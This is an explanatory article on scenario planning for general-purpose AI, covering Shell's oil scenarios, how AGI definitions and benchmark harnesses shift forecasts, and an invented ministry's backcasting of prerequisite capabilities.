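# Scenario planning for general-purpose AI: how to structure the exercise and identify what must come first

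## What a scenario exercise about general-purpose AI is

Scenario planning is a family of methods for preparing an organisation for a future that nobody can predict with confidence. Planners write several accounts of how events could unfold and then ask how well a plan would work in each. Armed forces and governments began to work this way in the 1950s, companies followed in the late 1960s and the 1970s, and researchers now apply the approach to artificial intelligence. They are most concerned with general-purpose problem solving, a hypothetical ability of one system to solve unfamiliar problems across many unrelated fields without being built for each one. Planners have to describe the worlds in which such a system exists and work out what would have to happen first.

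### The same event as forecast and as scenario

A scenario is a coherent account of one way the future could go, which planners use to prepare rather than to predict. A forecast is a statement of what will happen, or how likely it is, that someone can later score for accuracy.

An example of a forecast is that there is a 30 per cent chance that, by the end of 2030, one AI system will carry out unaided research projects in three unrelated sciences, each of which would take a skilled team a year. In January 2031 anyone can check whether this happened. One result is weak evidence of the forecaster's accuracy, because events with a 30 per cent chance sometimes happen, but about thirty of a hundred such forecasts should come true.

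In one scenario, a company finds in 2029 that its newest system can run year-long projects in chemistry, economics and epidemiology. It tells almost nobody and keeps the system for its own research for eighteen months. University departments first notice that the company's patents have multiplied, then that their best applicants have gone elsewhere. By the time a science minister asks for access, two larger countries have reserved most of the capacity. The five-year grants the ministry awarded in 2028 are now paying for work the system can finish in a week.

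Nobody should bet on that exact sequence. Its use lies in the questions it raises, such as whether the ministry could have found out sooner and whether its grants should run for five years at all. The forecast answers neither question, though it does bear on how much effort they deserve: at 3 per cent the minister might reasonably leave them alone. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, identify the gap from the forecaster's side. A decision-maker who hears that an event has a 20 per cent chance still does not know whether any action of hers would change that number. (Their review comes from the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation; language models drafted most of the text and the human researchers checked it.)

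### From nuclear war to oil

Herman Kahn, a physicist and strategist at RAND, spent the early Cold War analysing the consequences of a nuclear war. No such war had happened, so he had no record to extrapolate from. He later helped found the Hudson Institute, where in 1967 he led an exercise that looked ahead to the year 2000. Two planners from the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, Pierre Wack and Ted Newland, took part, according to *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history of the company's scenarios. The exercise produced two scenarios, one of free trade and harmony and one of growing tension, protectionism and state control. Shell's planners adopted both and renamed the first the "Belle Epoque".

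Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, explained why he distrusted Shell's computerised planning system, which looked six years ahead and assumed more of the same. Forecasts are usually right because the world usually changes little, so managers come to rely on them. But forecasts fail at the large shifts, when a company needs them most. The CIA's *Limits of Prediction* reaches a similar conclusion about intelligence analysts, who are good at extrapolating from the present but little better than chance at foreseeing a break from the norm.

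Wack's remedy was to divide the future into predetermined elements and critical uncertainties. Predetermined elements are events that have already occurred, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have yet to unfold. For example, if heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, a flood will reach Rishikesh within two days and Benares some days later. A critical uncertainty is a factor that greatly affects the outcome and whose course is unknown.

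Wack himself judged the first attempts poor. At Shell's French company he combined two uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and the government's oil policy, and got four scenarios that led only to obvious and conflicting strategies. A later set of four went to Shell's top managers, who found nothing in it to act on. The planners then studied the oil-producing countries one at a time. They found that no country had both ample reserves and the ability to spend much larger revenues at home, so none had a good reason to pump as much as the importing countries were counting on. The producers' output, which had looked uncertain, was therefore close to predetermined.

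In September 1972 the team presented two families of scenarios. In the A family, oil supply broke down around 1975; in the B family, enough oil somehow kept flowing. The breakdown came in the autumn of 1973. The planners were about two years off, but they had the direction right, which was still very useful to an oil company deciding whether to order tankers. Even so, Wack estimated that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on what they had heard.

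The method's reputation rests heavily on this episode, but its admirers disagree about what it proved. strategy+business, a management magazine, credits scenario planning with alerting Shell's directors in advance to the 1973 crisis, the 1979 price shock, the 1986 oil collapse and the fall of the Soviet Union. Harvard Business Review (2013) carried the opposite claim, that Shell-style scenarios were never really about prediction. *Ghost in a Shell* argues that the management literature inflated the story, and that a corporate history by economic historians on Shell's payroll helped make the scenarios into a brand. It adds that Shell also used the scenarios to alert British and American policymakers to the threat from the oil exporters' cartel. The most detailed evidence for the method is Wack's account of his own work, written twelve years later. It is good evidence that patient study of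 the actors can reveal a constraint that trend lines miss, but weak evidence that managers will then act, and Wack did not claim otherwise. *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick* (Schoemaker and Phadnis, 2026) reports that Shell's later scenarios, though perhaps less brilliant, had a far deeper effect once senior leaders owned them.

### The method reaches AI

AI researchers had no single scenario-planning technique to borrow. *The Origins and Evolution of Scenario Techniques in Long Range Business Planning* (Bradfield, Wright and colleagues, 2005) cites another writer's description of the field as "methodological chaos".

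AI scenarios at first attracted little interest. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) asked experts which questions and methods should come first in the study of AI's future. They invited 32 people, of whom 15 answered the opening questionnaire and 12 went on to rate the answers for importance and feasibility. The resulting agenda included concrete scenarios as one of several clusters of questions. In their survey of methods, they divided forecasting into statistical techniques and expert judgement, and classed scenario analysis as an auxiliary method outside both. Twelve raters are too few to represent the field, but the classification fits the period, when scenarios were treated as an addition to a forecast.

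In 2024, Convergence Analysis, a research organisation concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, centred a programme called AI Clarity on scenarios. The programme covered transformative AI, meaning AI that causes a large and lasting change to society, whatever its abilities. In this programme, an AI scenario is a possible pathway of AI development and deployment, including both technical and social changes. It can be as broad as one sentence about the kind of system that arrives or as detailed as a year-by-year account.

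The programme had two parts, exploring scenarios and evaluating strategies. In the first, the researchers would look for routes to catastrophe, collect other people's published scenarios, identify the factors on which those scenarios differed, and combine the factors into new ones. In the second, they would collect proposals for AI safety and governance, assess each across the scenarios, and recommend those that reduced the risk in all the plausible ones. They gave priority to futures in which transformative AI arrives within about ten years, reasoning that society would then have the least time to adapt. They also listed the risk that a detailed scenario might help someone find a faster route to the technology.

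### Why not simply forecast?

One reason to use scenarios is that forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive differ widely. AGI is AI that matches or exceeds people at most or all cognitive work, but the exact threshold differs by author, so each author must state it. Some heads of leading AI companies expect AGI within one to four years, while the median date in a large survey of researchers was 2047 for a closely related threshold. Clearer definitions would narrow that gap but not close it. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

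More discussion does not reliably help either. In its argument for scenario methods, Convergence Analysis cites a tournament on existential risks in which subject experts debated for months with "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at predicting shorter-term events. The two groups still did not converge on the risk from AI. Forecasters normally begin with a base rate, the frequency of an event among similar past cases, but the arrival of transformative AI has no past cases.

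A ministry that waits for experts to agree may spend its budget before they do. Sarma and colleagues point to defence planners, who prepare for a war over Taiwan without first settling its probability. These planners ask whether the event is plausible, whether it would matter and whether it would demand preparation. The comparison is fair up to a point. Generals have seen invasions and know roughly what one involves, but nobody has seen AGI arrive, so AI planners have much less evidence for judging what is plausible.

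That weakness contributes to the main objection to scenarios, which is that they let planners avoid saying what they expect. Peter Scoblic, who writes on foresight and national security, raised this objection in an interview, Mechanical Dolphin's *The Only Winning Move* (2020). Forecasters once believed that enough modelling would make the future knowable, and he said that some scenario planners make the opposite mistake by talking as if anything could happen and nothing could be known. In *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?*, Tetlock and Scoblic (2021) trace the disagreement to scenario planners' belief that there are too many possible futures to assign probabilities, which is why they speak only of plausibility. A planner who presents four futures without probabilities can never be wrong, but a minister with money for one programme still has to decide which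 future to prepare for.

Convergence Analysis concedes that although an ideal strategy would work in every scenario, most will work in only some, so someone has to judge which scenarios are more likely.

Shell's planners had made that judgement. Wack called the A family the most likely outcome and built the B family largely to discredit his managers' comfortable beliefs. One B scenario needed so much oil that the team named it "three miracles". For the first miracle alone, every oil province had to yield the necessary reserves, and Shell's exploration staff gave each a 30 per cent chance. With only three provinces and independent odds, the chance of all succeeding is under 3 per cent. By 1973 the team treated the disruption as certain. It kept two "phantom" scenarios, which delayed the disruption by five and fifteen years, to measure how much Shell would regret preparing too early. Some practitioners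 avoid judging likelihood, but the method does not require them to. *A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2020) argues for combining scenarios with probabilities.

### Three products, three kinds of decision

People use "scenario exercise" for three quite different things, and it matters which one a client asks for.

A set of contrasting futures is useful for choosing between plans. The UK government has published such a set for AI. Suppose a ministry must choose between building its own computing centre and keeping the money to rent capacity later. It can ask how each option fares if AI progress stalls, if a few companies keep the best systems to themselves, or if capable systems become cheap and common. The descriptions of these futures can be fairly brief because the comparison depends mainly on how the futures differ.

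A single detailed path is useful for deciding the order and timing of actions. Its writer has to state who learns what, in which month, and what they can lawfully do about it, which exposes gaps that a one-page summary would hide. For example, the ministry might discover that it would need the power to inspect AI systems in 2029, and that the law granting that power would take two years to pass. A single path is a bad basis for choosing between plans, because any plan can look good in a future written to suit it.

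A played exercise suits decisions about authority and coordination, such as who may act, whom they must consult, and what they will ask for when time is short. The usual form is the tabletop exercise, a facilitated session in which people play decision-makers facing a scenario. Sarma and colleagues describe wargames from 2024 in which the players' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much lead time they thought they had. If the organiser doesn't specify both, the results will mostly reflect the players' assumptions.

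### The ministry team's task

In an invented example, a planning team in a national science ministry must advise its minister in 2027 on how to prepare for the years to 2032. The team has six officials, nine months, and three existing proposals to consider: the computing centre, a large expansion of doctoral training, and a unit to test AI systems. Some of what will happen in that period is predetermined in Wack's sense. A student who begins a four-year doctorate in autumn 2027 will finish in 2031, whatever AI can do by then, so the minister has to commit before the main uncertainties are resolved.

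The team needs all three products because it has to choose between plans, time them and find out who would carry them out. It settles on the following order of work and expects to correct earlier steps as it learns.

1. Define the end state, meaning the hypothetical system or world that the scenarios lead up to, in words that would let someone tell whether it has arrived.
2. Work backwards: start from the end state and ask what must be true before it, which the planning literature calls backcasting. This gives a list of intermediate capabilities, the abilities that AI would have to show, or would probably show, before the end state.
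3. Put rough dates on those capabilities from measured trends. One such measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, such as 50 or 80 per cent.
4. Choose the critical uncertainties and build a set of contrasting futures from them. One candidate is the speed of takeoff, the period in which AI passes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If the uncertainties are many, the team can use morphological analysis: list the possible values of each, combine them, and remove the combinations that contradict themselves.
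5. Write one of the futures out in detail, year by year.
6. Attach probabilities, so that the minister can see what the team expects.
7. Run a tabletop exercise with the officials who would hold the real posts.
8. Test the three proposals against every scenario and choose warning signs, observable events or measurements that make one scenario more likely than the others. Some of these become triggers: warning signs with a threshold at which the ministry has agreed in advance to act or to revise the plan.

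## Defining the system the scenario assumes

In the invented example, the six ministry officials start by agreeing that AGI will exist by 2032. They agree only because each understands the statement differently. One imagines a system that could pass any university examination, another a system that could do her own job, and a third a country where hardly anyone works in research. Their scenarios would describe three different worlds, and in 2032 they might still be arguing about whether AGI had arrived. To be usable, an end state must be defined so that people with opposite views of AI could check whether it had been reached and get the same answer.

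### How wording moves the date

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. In one question of the October 2023 survey, they asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". In another, they asked when machines could do the same for every occupation. The combined answers gave a 50 per cent chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047, and a 50 per cent chance of full automation of labour by 2116.

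That gap of 69 years is hard to justify. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that was better at every task should also be better at every occupation, or very nearly. Grace and colleagues also found gaps of more than sixty years in their 2016 and 2022 surveys, and they do not know the cause. Respondents to the occupations question had just estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had tried to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated, which could easily have led them to give later dates. Only the tasks question came with an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

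Sarma and colleagues explain the later date differently, saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. But both questions in the questionnaire included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", which counts against this explanation, although some respondents may have ignored the instruction.

Even forecasts of a single event depend on how the question is asked. Respondents asked for the year by which machines would have a 50 per cent chance of outperforming people at every task put it 17 years away. Those asked for the probability at fixed dates gave answers that implied 34 years.

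For a ministry planning to 2032, the wording determines whether the forecast chance of human-level AI arriving within the planning period is at least 10 per cent. The tasks forecast reached that level in 2027, but the occupations forecast did not reach it until 2037. Using an established label does not help much either. Grace and colleagues call their tasks threshold "high-level machine intelligence", but an older survey used the same name for machines that could do most professions as well as a typical person, which is a far lower threshold.

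### Tasks, levels, abilities and effects

The most familiar definitions are based on task performance. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A planner can list kinds of work and check each one, but has to decide which kinds count and how many make "most". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed five tests, including understanding a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and writing a 10,000-line program without bugs. A system that fails some of these may well not be general, but passing such a short list proves little because the system could still be incapable of other tasks.

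Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) set out Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI in *Position*. The levels rate a system by breadth and performance. Breadth is either narrow or general, and general means a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Performance has five levels above "no AI". Above the lowest of these, systems are compared with adults who already have the relevant skill.

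| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General systems, as rated in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT and similar chatbots |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, at chess | None |
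| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, at predicting protein structures | None |

The table clarifies some old disagreements. Morris and colleagues match OpenAI's charter to the exceptional level and several academic definitions to the competent level, so two people who both say "AGI" may mean systems two levels apart. They rate autonomy on a separate scale, because the owner of a very capable system may still choose to use it only as a tool. They say the share of tasks a general system must master at its level is probably very high but below 100 per cent. They give no exact figure, so anyone who uses the levels as an end state has to supply one.

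The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, measures AI against human abilities. Its *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* describes how 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts built nine scales with five levels each. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and level 5 covers every aspect of the human ability. *Overview of current AI capabilities*, also from the OECD, puts AI at level 3 on four scales (language; creativity; vision; and knowledge, learning and memory) and at level 2 on the other five (social interaction; problem solving; metacognition and critical thinking; the manipulation of objects; and robotic intelligence). Those ratings describe AI as of November 2024 and are now useful mainly to illustrate how the scales work.

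The OECD suggests level 5 on all nine scales as a possible benchmark for human-level general intelligence. This benchmark has a serious gap as an end state, because each rating reflects the best AI of any type. For example, the rating of 3 for creativity is based on the game-playing program AlphaZero, while language models were typically at 2. Nine different systems could therefore each reach level 5 on a different scale without any of them being general. The OECD fairly criticises DeepMind's superhuman level as too abstract to measure, but its own experts had to estimate the upper levels where no good tests existed.

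Transformative AI is defined by its effect rather than its ability, so a planner has to say how large the effect must be. Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, set the bar at a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Forecasters often turn this into a number, such as a tenfold acceleration in economic growth. The definition concerns what governments ultimately care about. However, statisticians could not confirm that this end state had arrived until the change was well under way, which is too late for a ministry that needs time to prepare.

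### Capability, deployment and transformation

Sarma and colleagues divide the arrival of AGI into three stages. Capability begins when a system can first do the work, probably inside the company that built it. Deployment comes when people use the system in common products and workflows. Transformation begins when the system measurably affects productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 may both be right.

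Nobody knows how long the gaps between the stages will be. American manufacturers began adopting electricity two to four decades before it raised productivity across the sector. ChatGPT, by contrast, reached 100 million users within two months, and very capable systems might help speed up their own deployment. But a large number of users is not a productivity gain, so ChatGPT's growth is better evidence that deployment can quickly follow capability than that transformation can quickly follow deployment.

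Security decisions depend on capability, because a system that can break into computer networks is dangerous even before anyone sells it and even if it isn't general. In the invented example, the unit that tests AI systems therefore has to be working before the end state arrives. The decision about the computing centre depends mainly on deployment, meaning whether the country's researchers can rent access to the best systems, at what price and on whose terms.

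Doctoral training depends on transformation, because its value lies partly in the jobs graduates will find. Sarma and colleagues suggest that education policy can follow observed economic effects, since these allow more time to adjust. That may work for a six-month retraining course, but it works badly for a doctorate, which the ministry has to fund years before any effect shows.

Some frameworks also set thresholds for inputs, such as the amount of computing used to train a system. Regulators can observe the amount of computing more easily than ability. But the same amount can produce systems of very different ability, and developers can stay just below the threshold. Sarma and colleagues treat input thresholds as a supplement.

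### One model, two scores

A threshold based on a test can fail, even though it looks safer than one based on a phrase. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions, so players have to explore, guess the goal and work out the rules. People can solve all of them. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's newest model received two scores on the test on 3 September 2026, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent. If a planner had written that AGI arrives when a model scores 90 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, the model would have both passed the threshold and missed it by about 27 points that day.

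The two scores came from different harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and controls what the model can see and remember. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 35.2 per cent on the Standard harness and 96.7 per cent on the Provider Adapter harness.

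OpenAI had argued in July that the harness was lowering its models' scores. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent when OpenAI retained the model's reasoning and condensed the history. OpenAI stood to benefit from that finding, but ARC Prize's own runs in September also support it.

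The Standard harness is better for comparing companies, and the other harness shows what a customer could get from the model. People easily mix them up. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article by the technology news site TNW, reports a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although only the second figure came from the Standard harness. TNW had published the comparison itself.

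*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people will use. The paper accepts that a model will then seem to become more intelligent when someone writes better software around it, much as a person might with a calculator. It also recommends giving human participants the same tools. The whole system is the right thing for a planner to test, provided that the scenario's end state specifies in advance which tools and surrounding software are allowed.

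Even the higher score did not establish whether Astra was AGI. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person. Astra used fewer moves than the median human player on 96 per cent of levels, but ARC Prize does not claim that it is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of the world lacks.

### Is there a threshold at all?

Some people doubt that AGI is a coherent threshold, however well it is measured. AI abilities are uneven, or "jagged", and improve at different speeds, so these critics see no natural point at which a collection of them becomes general. If a system counts as AGI only when it matches people at everything, the date depends entirely on its weakest ability, and its strongest may already have changed the world by then. If an average is enough, a system with almost no long-term memory could compensate by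 being superb at mathematics. Sarma and colleagues describe one scoring scheme of this type, which gave GPT-5 57 per cent of a full AGI score despite critical deficits in long-term memory.

Burnell and colleagues respond by replacing the point with a profile of ten mental faculties, including memory, attention, reasoning and social cognition. Testers would give a system and a large sample of adults the same tasks for each faculty, then report what percentage of the people the system outperformed. The profile would show both the weak memory and the superb mathematics. Morris and colleagues add that people's abilities are uneven too, and that nobody concludes from this that people lack general intelligence.

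The reply that human abilities are also uneven is only partly convincing, since a person who is good at law rarely fails at things a child can do, and AI systems sometimes have. The profile is a better answer, but a ministry can't tell from it when to act, and Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still have to show how each faculty relates to performance in real work. For planning, a threshold can be useful without marking a natural boundary, as a legal voting age is, but planners have to specify which abilities matter for a particular decision and how much weakness is tolerable. The objection therefore holds against "AGI" as an unexplained word, but not against a specified end state.

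### The ministry's end state, clause by clause

The team's draft definition, a fictional example like the rest of its work, is that one system completes 80 per cent of month-long computer projects from 20 unrelated occupations, at expert standard, without training for each. It covers only capability. The officials then test each clause by looking for a system that would meet its wording without being general, or a general system that would fail it.

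"One system" could mean twenty specialised programs behind a single login. The team allows this because a user might never notice the difference, but the developer must fix one configuration, including the harness, before anyone chooses the projects. Once the system has the brief, nobody may help it except by answering questions that a client would answer for a human professional.

A system could reach 80 per cent by completing every project in 16 occupations and none in the other four, so the team also requires it to complete at least half the projects in every occupation. The team plans ten projects in each, 200 in all. It calculates that, if the results are independent, a system with a true success rate of 80 per cent in every occupation would have about a 12 per cent chance of completing fewer than five of the ten projects in at least one occupation. Its overall score could easily be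 off by five or six points. The team accepts both risks. It allows one attempt per project, because a developer with fifty attempts could submit only the best.

"Month-long" refers to the time a skilled person would need, about 160 working hours, as in measurements of time horizons. Because 160 separate one-hour translations would also add up to a month, the team requires projects in which later work depends on earlier results, so that a mistake in the first week can ruin the work in the fourth. It also gives the system no more than a month to finish. It sets no limit on cost, because a system that costs more than the expert still has the capability. The team still records the cost, which will matter a great deal for deployment.

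The words "computer projects" exclude physical work. Morris and colleagues also exclude it, partly because robotics lags behind. This exclusion is large for a science ministry, since a chemist's month at the bench does not count. Any later scenario in which this system runs a laboratory must explain who or what does the physical work.

The team will draw the 20 occupations by lot once the configuration is fixed, with no two from the same major group in the national classification of jobs. If the developer picked them, all 20 might be types of programming. Some draws would still be too easy, so the team will also use an OECD measure of occupations' exposure to AI, which compares the abilities each occupation requires with those AI already has. At least half of the 20 must have a wide gap between the two.

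"Expert standard" is the hardest term to define. Levels of AGI requires an expert-level system to match the 90th percentile of skilled adults, but finding that percentile would require many people to spend a month each on every project. Burnell and colleagues propose sampling adults with at least a secondary education, which would set a very low bar for tax law. The standard also depends on what tools the experts have. Professionals in 2031 will probably work with AI themselves, so comparing the system with them would raise the bar every year.

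The team chooses work that experienced professionals completed in 2026 and never published. Practitioners will judge it alongside the system's work without knowing which is which, and a project counts as complete if they rate the system's version at least as good. Using old work also saves money, because one expert doing each of the 200 projects afresh would take almost 17 years of paid labour. The team adds a cheap preliminary round of one project per occupation and stops if the system completes fewer than 12 of the 20. A system with a true success rate of 80 per cent would fail that round about 1 per cent of the time.

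If a system succeeds on 80 per cent of projects but gives no warning when it fails, somebody has to check every project to find the one in five that is wrong. Morris and colleagues regard knowing when to ask for help as essential to generality. The team does not make this a condition but will record how often the system flagged its own failures.

The team cannot apply "without training for each" literally, because developers train language models on text from nearly every occupation. It wants to exclude special preparation, so once the occupations are drawn by lot, the developer may not retrain the system or write new instructions or tools for those occupations. The system may read whatever a new employee would receive. Unpublished projects also help, because the system cannot have seen the answers in training. Burnell and colleagues recommend hidden tests for that reason, along with an independent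 check of the tasks and results.

The revised end state reads:

> One system, in one configuration fixed in advance, attempts 200 unpublished computer projects once each, ten from each of 20 randomly chosen occupations. Each project would take an experienced professional about a month, and its later stages depend on earlier ones. The system receives no occupation-specific preparation and no human help beyond the answers a client would ordinarily give. It completes at least 160 of the projects, including at least five in every occupation, within a month each, and blind judges rate the completed work at least as high as professional work from 2026.

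This wording is much less elegant than "AGI will exist by 2032", but it gives the officials far less to argue about. It leaves out who controls the system, what it costs and how it tends to behave when its instructions are unclear, because those can differ between scenarios. The team writes separate thresholds for the later stages. Deployment begins when any university in the country can buy a completed project for less than a professional's monthly salary. Transformation begins when a quarter of the ministry's grant-holders have replaced at least one research post with such a system.

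The team also names three outsiders to decide whether the end state has arrived, including one who expects AGI within a few years and one who thinks it is decades away. They may answer "yes", "no" or "untested". "Untested" is necessary because a company could have such a system for months before letting anyone examine it.

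## Working out which capabilities must come first

An end state describes only where a scenario finishes. Most of the decisions a ministry can still influence come earlier, so its planners work backwards from the end state to find out what else would have to happen, and in what order. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a set of scenarios for UK policymakers, defines backcasting as a tool for finding the steps that would deliver a preferred future. The ministry's planners don't have to prefer the end state they are studying, so they look for the steps it would require, whoever took them and whether or not the ministry liked them.

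### From a list to a diagram

The team first collects candidate capabilities from people who can explain why they think an AI system would need them. These people should disagree with one another, because researchers tend to nominate whatever they work on. Gruetzemacher and Paradice (2019), in *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI*, compare two lists for human-level AI (HLAI). Mikolov and colleagues (2016) focused on communication and learning, and proposed raising a machine from a blank slate in a simulated "kindergarten", where a scripted teacher would set tasks and give rewards. Lake and colleagues (2017) drew more on child psychology, and included an intuitive grasp of physics and of other minds, the ability to build new ideas out of old parts, an understanding of cause and effect, and learning how to learn. Kinas (2026), in *Insights from the Frontier*, summarises eight interviews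 from January 2026 with company heads, researchers and other public figures. Their list of what present systems lack includes continual learning, long-range planning, robustness and "world models", meaning internal representations of how the world works.

These lists mix abilities with ways of producing them. A simulated kindergarten, for example, is a training method, and today's language models did without one because they learned largely from text people had already written. The team rewrites each such entry as something an outsider could watch a system do. "Has a world model" might become "predicts correctly what will go wrong if somebody skips a step of an unfamiliar procedure".

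Then, for each candidate, one official tries to describe a system that reaches the end state without it. For example, a system that could neither hear nor talk could still receive briefs and submit work in writing, so understanding speech comes off the list of necessary abilities, even though it seems natural for a general system to have it. If, after an honest attempt, nobody can describe a system that reaches the end state without a given ability, that ability stays on the list. The task should go to someone who doubts that the ability matters, because a believer will give up too early.

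Candidates that survive are necessary. The others may still be worth keeping if they usually come before the end state or speed up progress towards it. For example, a system will probably complete week-long projects before month-long ones, and anything that can do a month of work can surely do a week. But a developer could go from day-long to month-long projects with a single new model, or keep the intermediate model private, so the public might never see a week-long stage. A planner who waits for that stage before acting could wait too long. Cheaper chips or larger budgets speed up progress, but the end state could still arrive later without them.

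The team then draws the necessary abilities as boxes below the end state, with two types of link. An "all of" link means everything below must be in place, while an "any of" link means one route is enough. The type of link has a large effect on dates. Suppose three abilities will arrive in 2028, 2029 and 2031. The end state cannot come before 2031 if it needs all of them, but it could come in 2028 if any one is enough.

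Wrongly marking a box as necessary, or overlooking an alternative route, can only push the estimated date of the end state later. Omitting a necessary ability makes the estimate earlier. Teams that list everything machines currently do badly will therefore tend towards late dates, whatever the true date is. Planners should split each box until someone could test it, and no further.

### Mapping with many technologies

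In 2009 a workshop of thirteen experts tried to agree on milestones between the AI of the day and human-level intelligence. They settled on seven, which included learning to play video games in general, preschool learning, reading comprehension, school learning and, at the top, a test of whether a machine could do ordinary human jobs. They placed these on a grid whose axes came from two theories of child development. Gruetzemacher and Paradice recount that the organisers struggled to get consensus on much at all, and that participants tended to advocate roadmaps that fitted their own research. The organisers concluded that reaching human-level AI was like climbing a mountain with many possible paths, and that it is hard to tell which path is easiest.

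By 2019, AI had arguably completed up to half of the grid's milestones. The order of the milestones has held up less well than their content. The experts ordered them as they occur in a child's life, with preschool before school. But AI systems can now pass professional exams in law and medicine, while general-purpose robots still face serious limits in hardware and data. The order in which people usually develop abilities turned out to be a poor guide to what machines need first. The grid also had no links between milestones, so readers could not tell which depended on which.

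Scenario network mapping was meant to supply the links. Dennis List, who works on methods for studying the future, introduced the technique in 2005, and Gruetzemacher and Paradice proposed adapting it to AI. It typically handles 30 to 50 scenarios, compared with two to eight in traditional methods. Each scenario is small, and in the AI version each stands for a future technology. Arrows between scenarios represent causal links. Every scenario is complete in itself but also belongs to a larger one and can be broken into smaller ones, so a group can add detail to one part of the map without redrawing the rest.

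A typical exercise brings about twenty experts together for four half-day workshops. They generate several hundred possible scenarios, discard most as implausible or repetitive, and arrange the remaining few dozen into paths. People can later add, remove or move scenarios as evidence arrives. Gruetzemacher (2019), in *A Holistic Framework for Forecasting Transformative AI*, lists two drawbacks, the time the exercise takes and the need for 15 to 20 experts. He also proposes a variant, judgmental distillation mapping, which assigns probabilities to 6 to 30 scenarios but requires still more effort and a more diverse group of experts.

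In his dissertation, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher (2020) developed and demonstrated two new mapping methods, alongside a survey, interviews and other techniques. He consulted some of the world's leading specialists in particular branches of AI, and two of the techniques produced forecasts. The demonstration shows that people can carry out the methods, but not that the resulting maps are accurate. Another reason for caution is that planners normally use such maps for markets, economic conditions and the pace of research in neighbouring fields, and rarely for the technical parts of an invention. Gruetzemacher and Paradice argue that human-level AI is a special case, where ordinary roadmapping fails because researchers are trying to create an artificial mind. However, the failure of roadmapping is only weak evidence that another method will work.

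An arrow from one technology to another also doesn't show whether the first is required or is just one way to reach the second. The ministry team therefore uses the workshop method but adds its own "all of" and "any of" links. In the invented example, the team invites ten outsiders for two half-days. They write 160 cards, remove duplicates and training methods, and sort the rest into seven groups: long unaided work, reliability, unfamiliar problems, learning after deployment, original ideas, working with people, and physical skill.

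### The seven abilities in 2026

The Government Office for Science describes three levels that AI might reach by 2030, depending on whether progress slows, continues or accelerates sharply. The team can use the lowest and highest levels as the ends of a rough scale for each ability.

| Ability | Lowest level for 2030 | Highest level for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Long unaided work | Tasks lasting days, in fields such as software where a computer can check the result | Goals pursued over any length of time |
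| Reliability | Better than in 2026, but people still step in now and then | Errors exceptionally rare |
| Unfamiliar problems | Weak at open-ended tasks | Better than experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Learning after deployment | A basic ability to adapt, with little retained | Continuous learning |
| Original ideas | Few new insights | Decades of scientific breakthroughs within years |
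| Working with people | A competent assistant on well-defined tasks | Lasting relationships and an evolving identity |
| Physical skill | Precise, repetitive work in factories | Complex work in changing surroundings |

Even at the lowest level, systems write nearly all code and contribute to drug discovery. At the middle level, they complete tasks that could take an experienced person a month or longer, but they only match an average human at most cognitive tasks. The ministry's end state requires month-long projects at professional standard in every occupation drawn, so it lies between the middle and highest levels. An official who equated "AGI" with the most dramatic of the UK scenarios would have planned for a much stronger system than the team defined.

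In each level, all the abilities improve together, which makes the scenarios easier to write but isn't an empirical finding. Real progress has been uneven, so the team examines the abilities one at a time.

**Long unaided work** is necessary because it is part of the end state. In February 2026 the best models could complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours, according to METR figures cited by the Government Office for Science, whereas a month of work is about 160 hours. Much less is known about other occupations, and the Government Office warns that the figure does not imply equal autonomy in them. The system could keep the whole month's work in memory, or it could work in short stretches and leave itself good notes, as hospital staff do when shifts change. The team draws these as two routes with an "any of" link.

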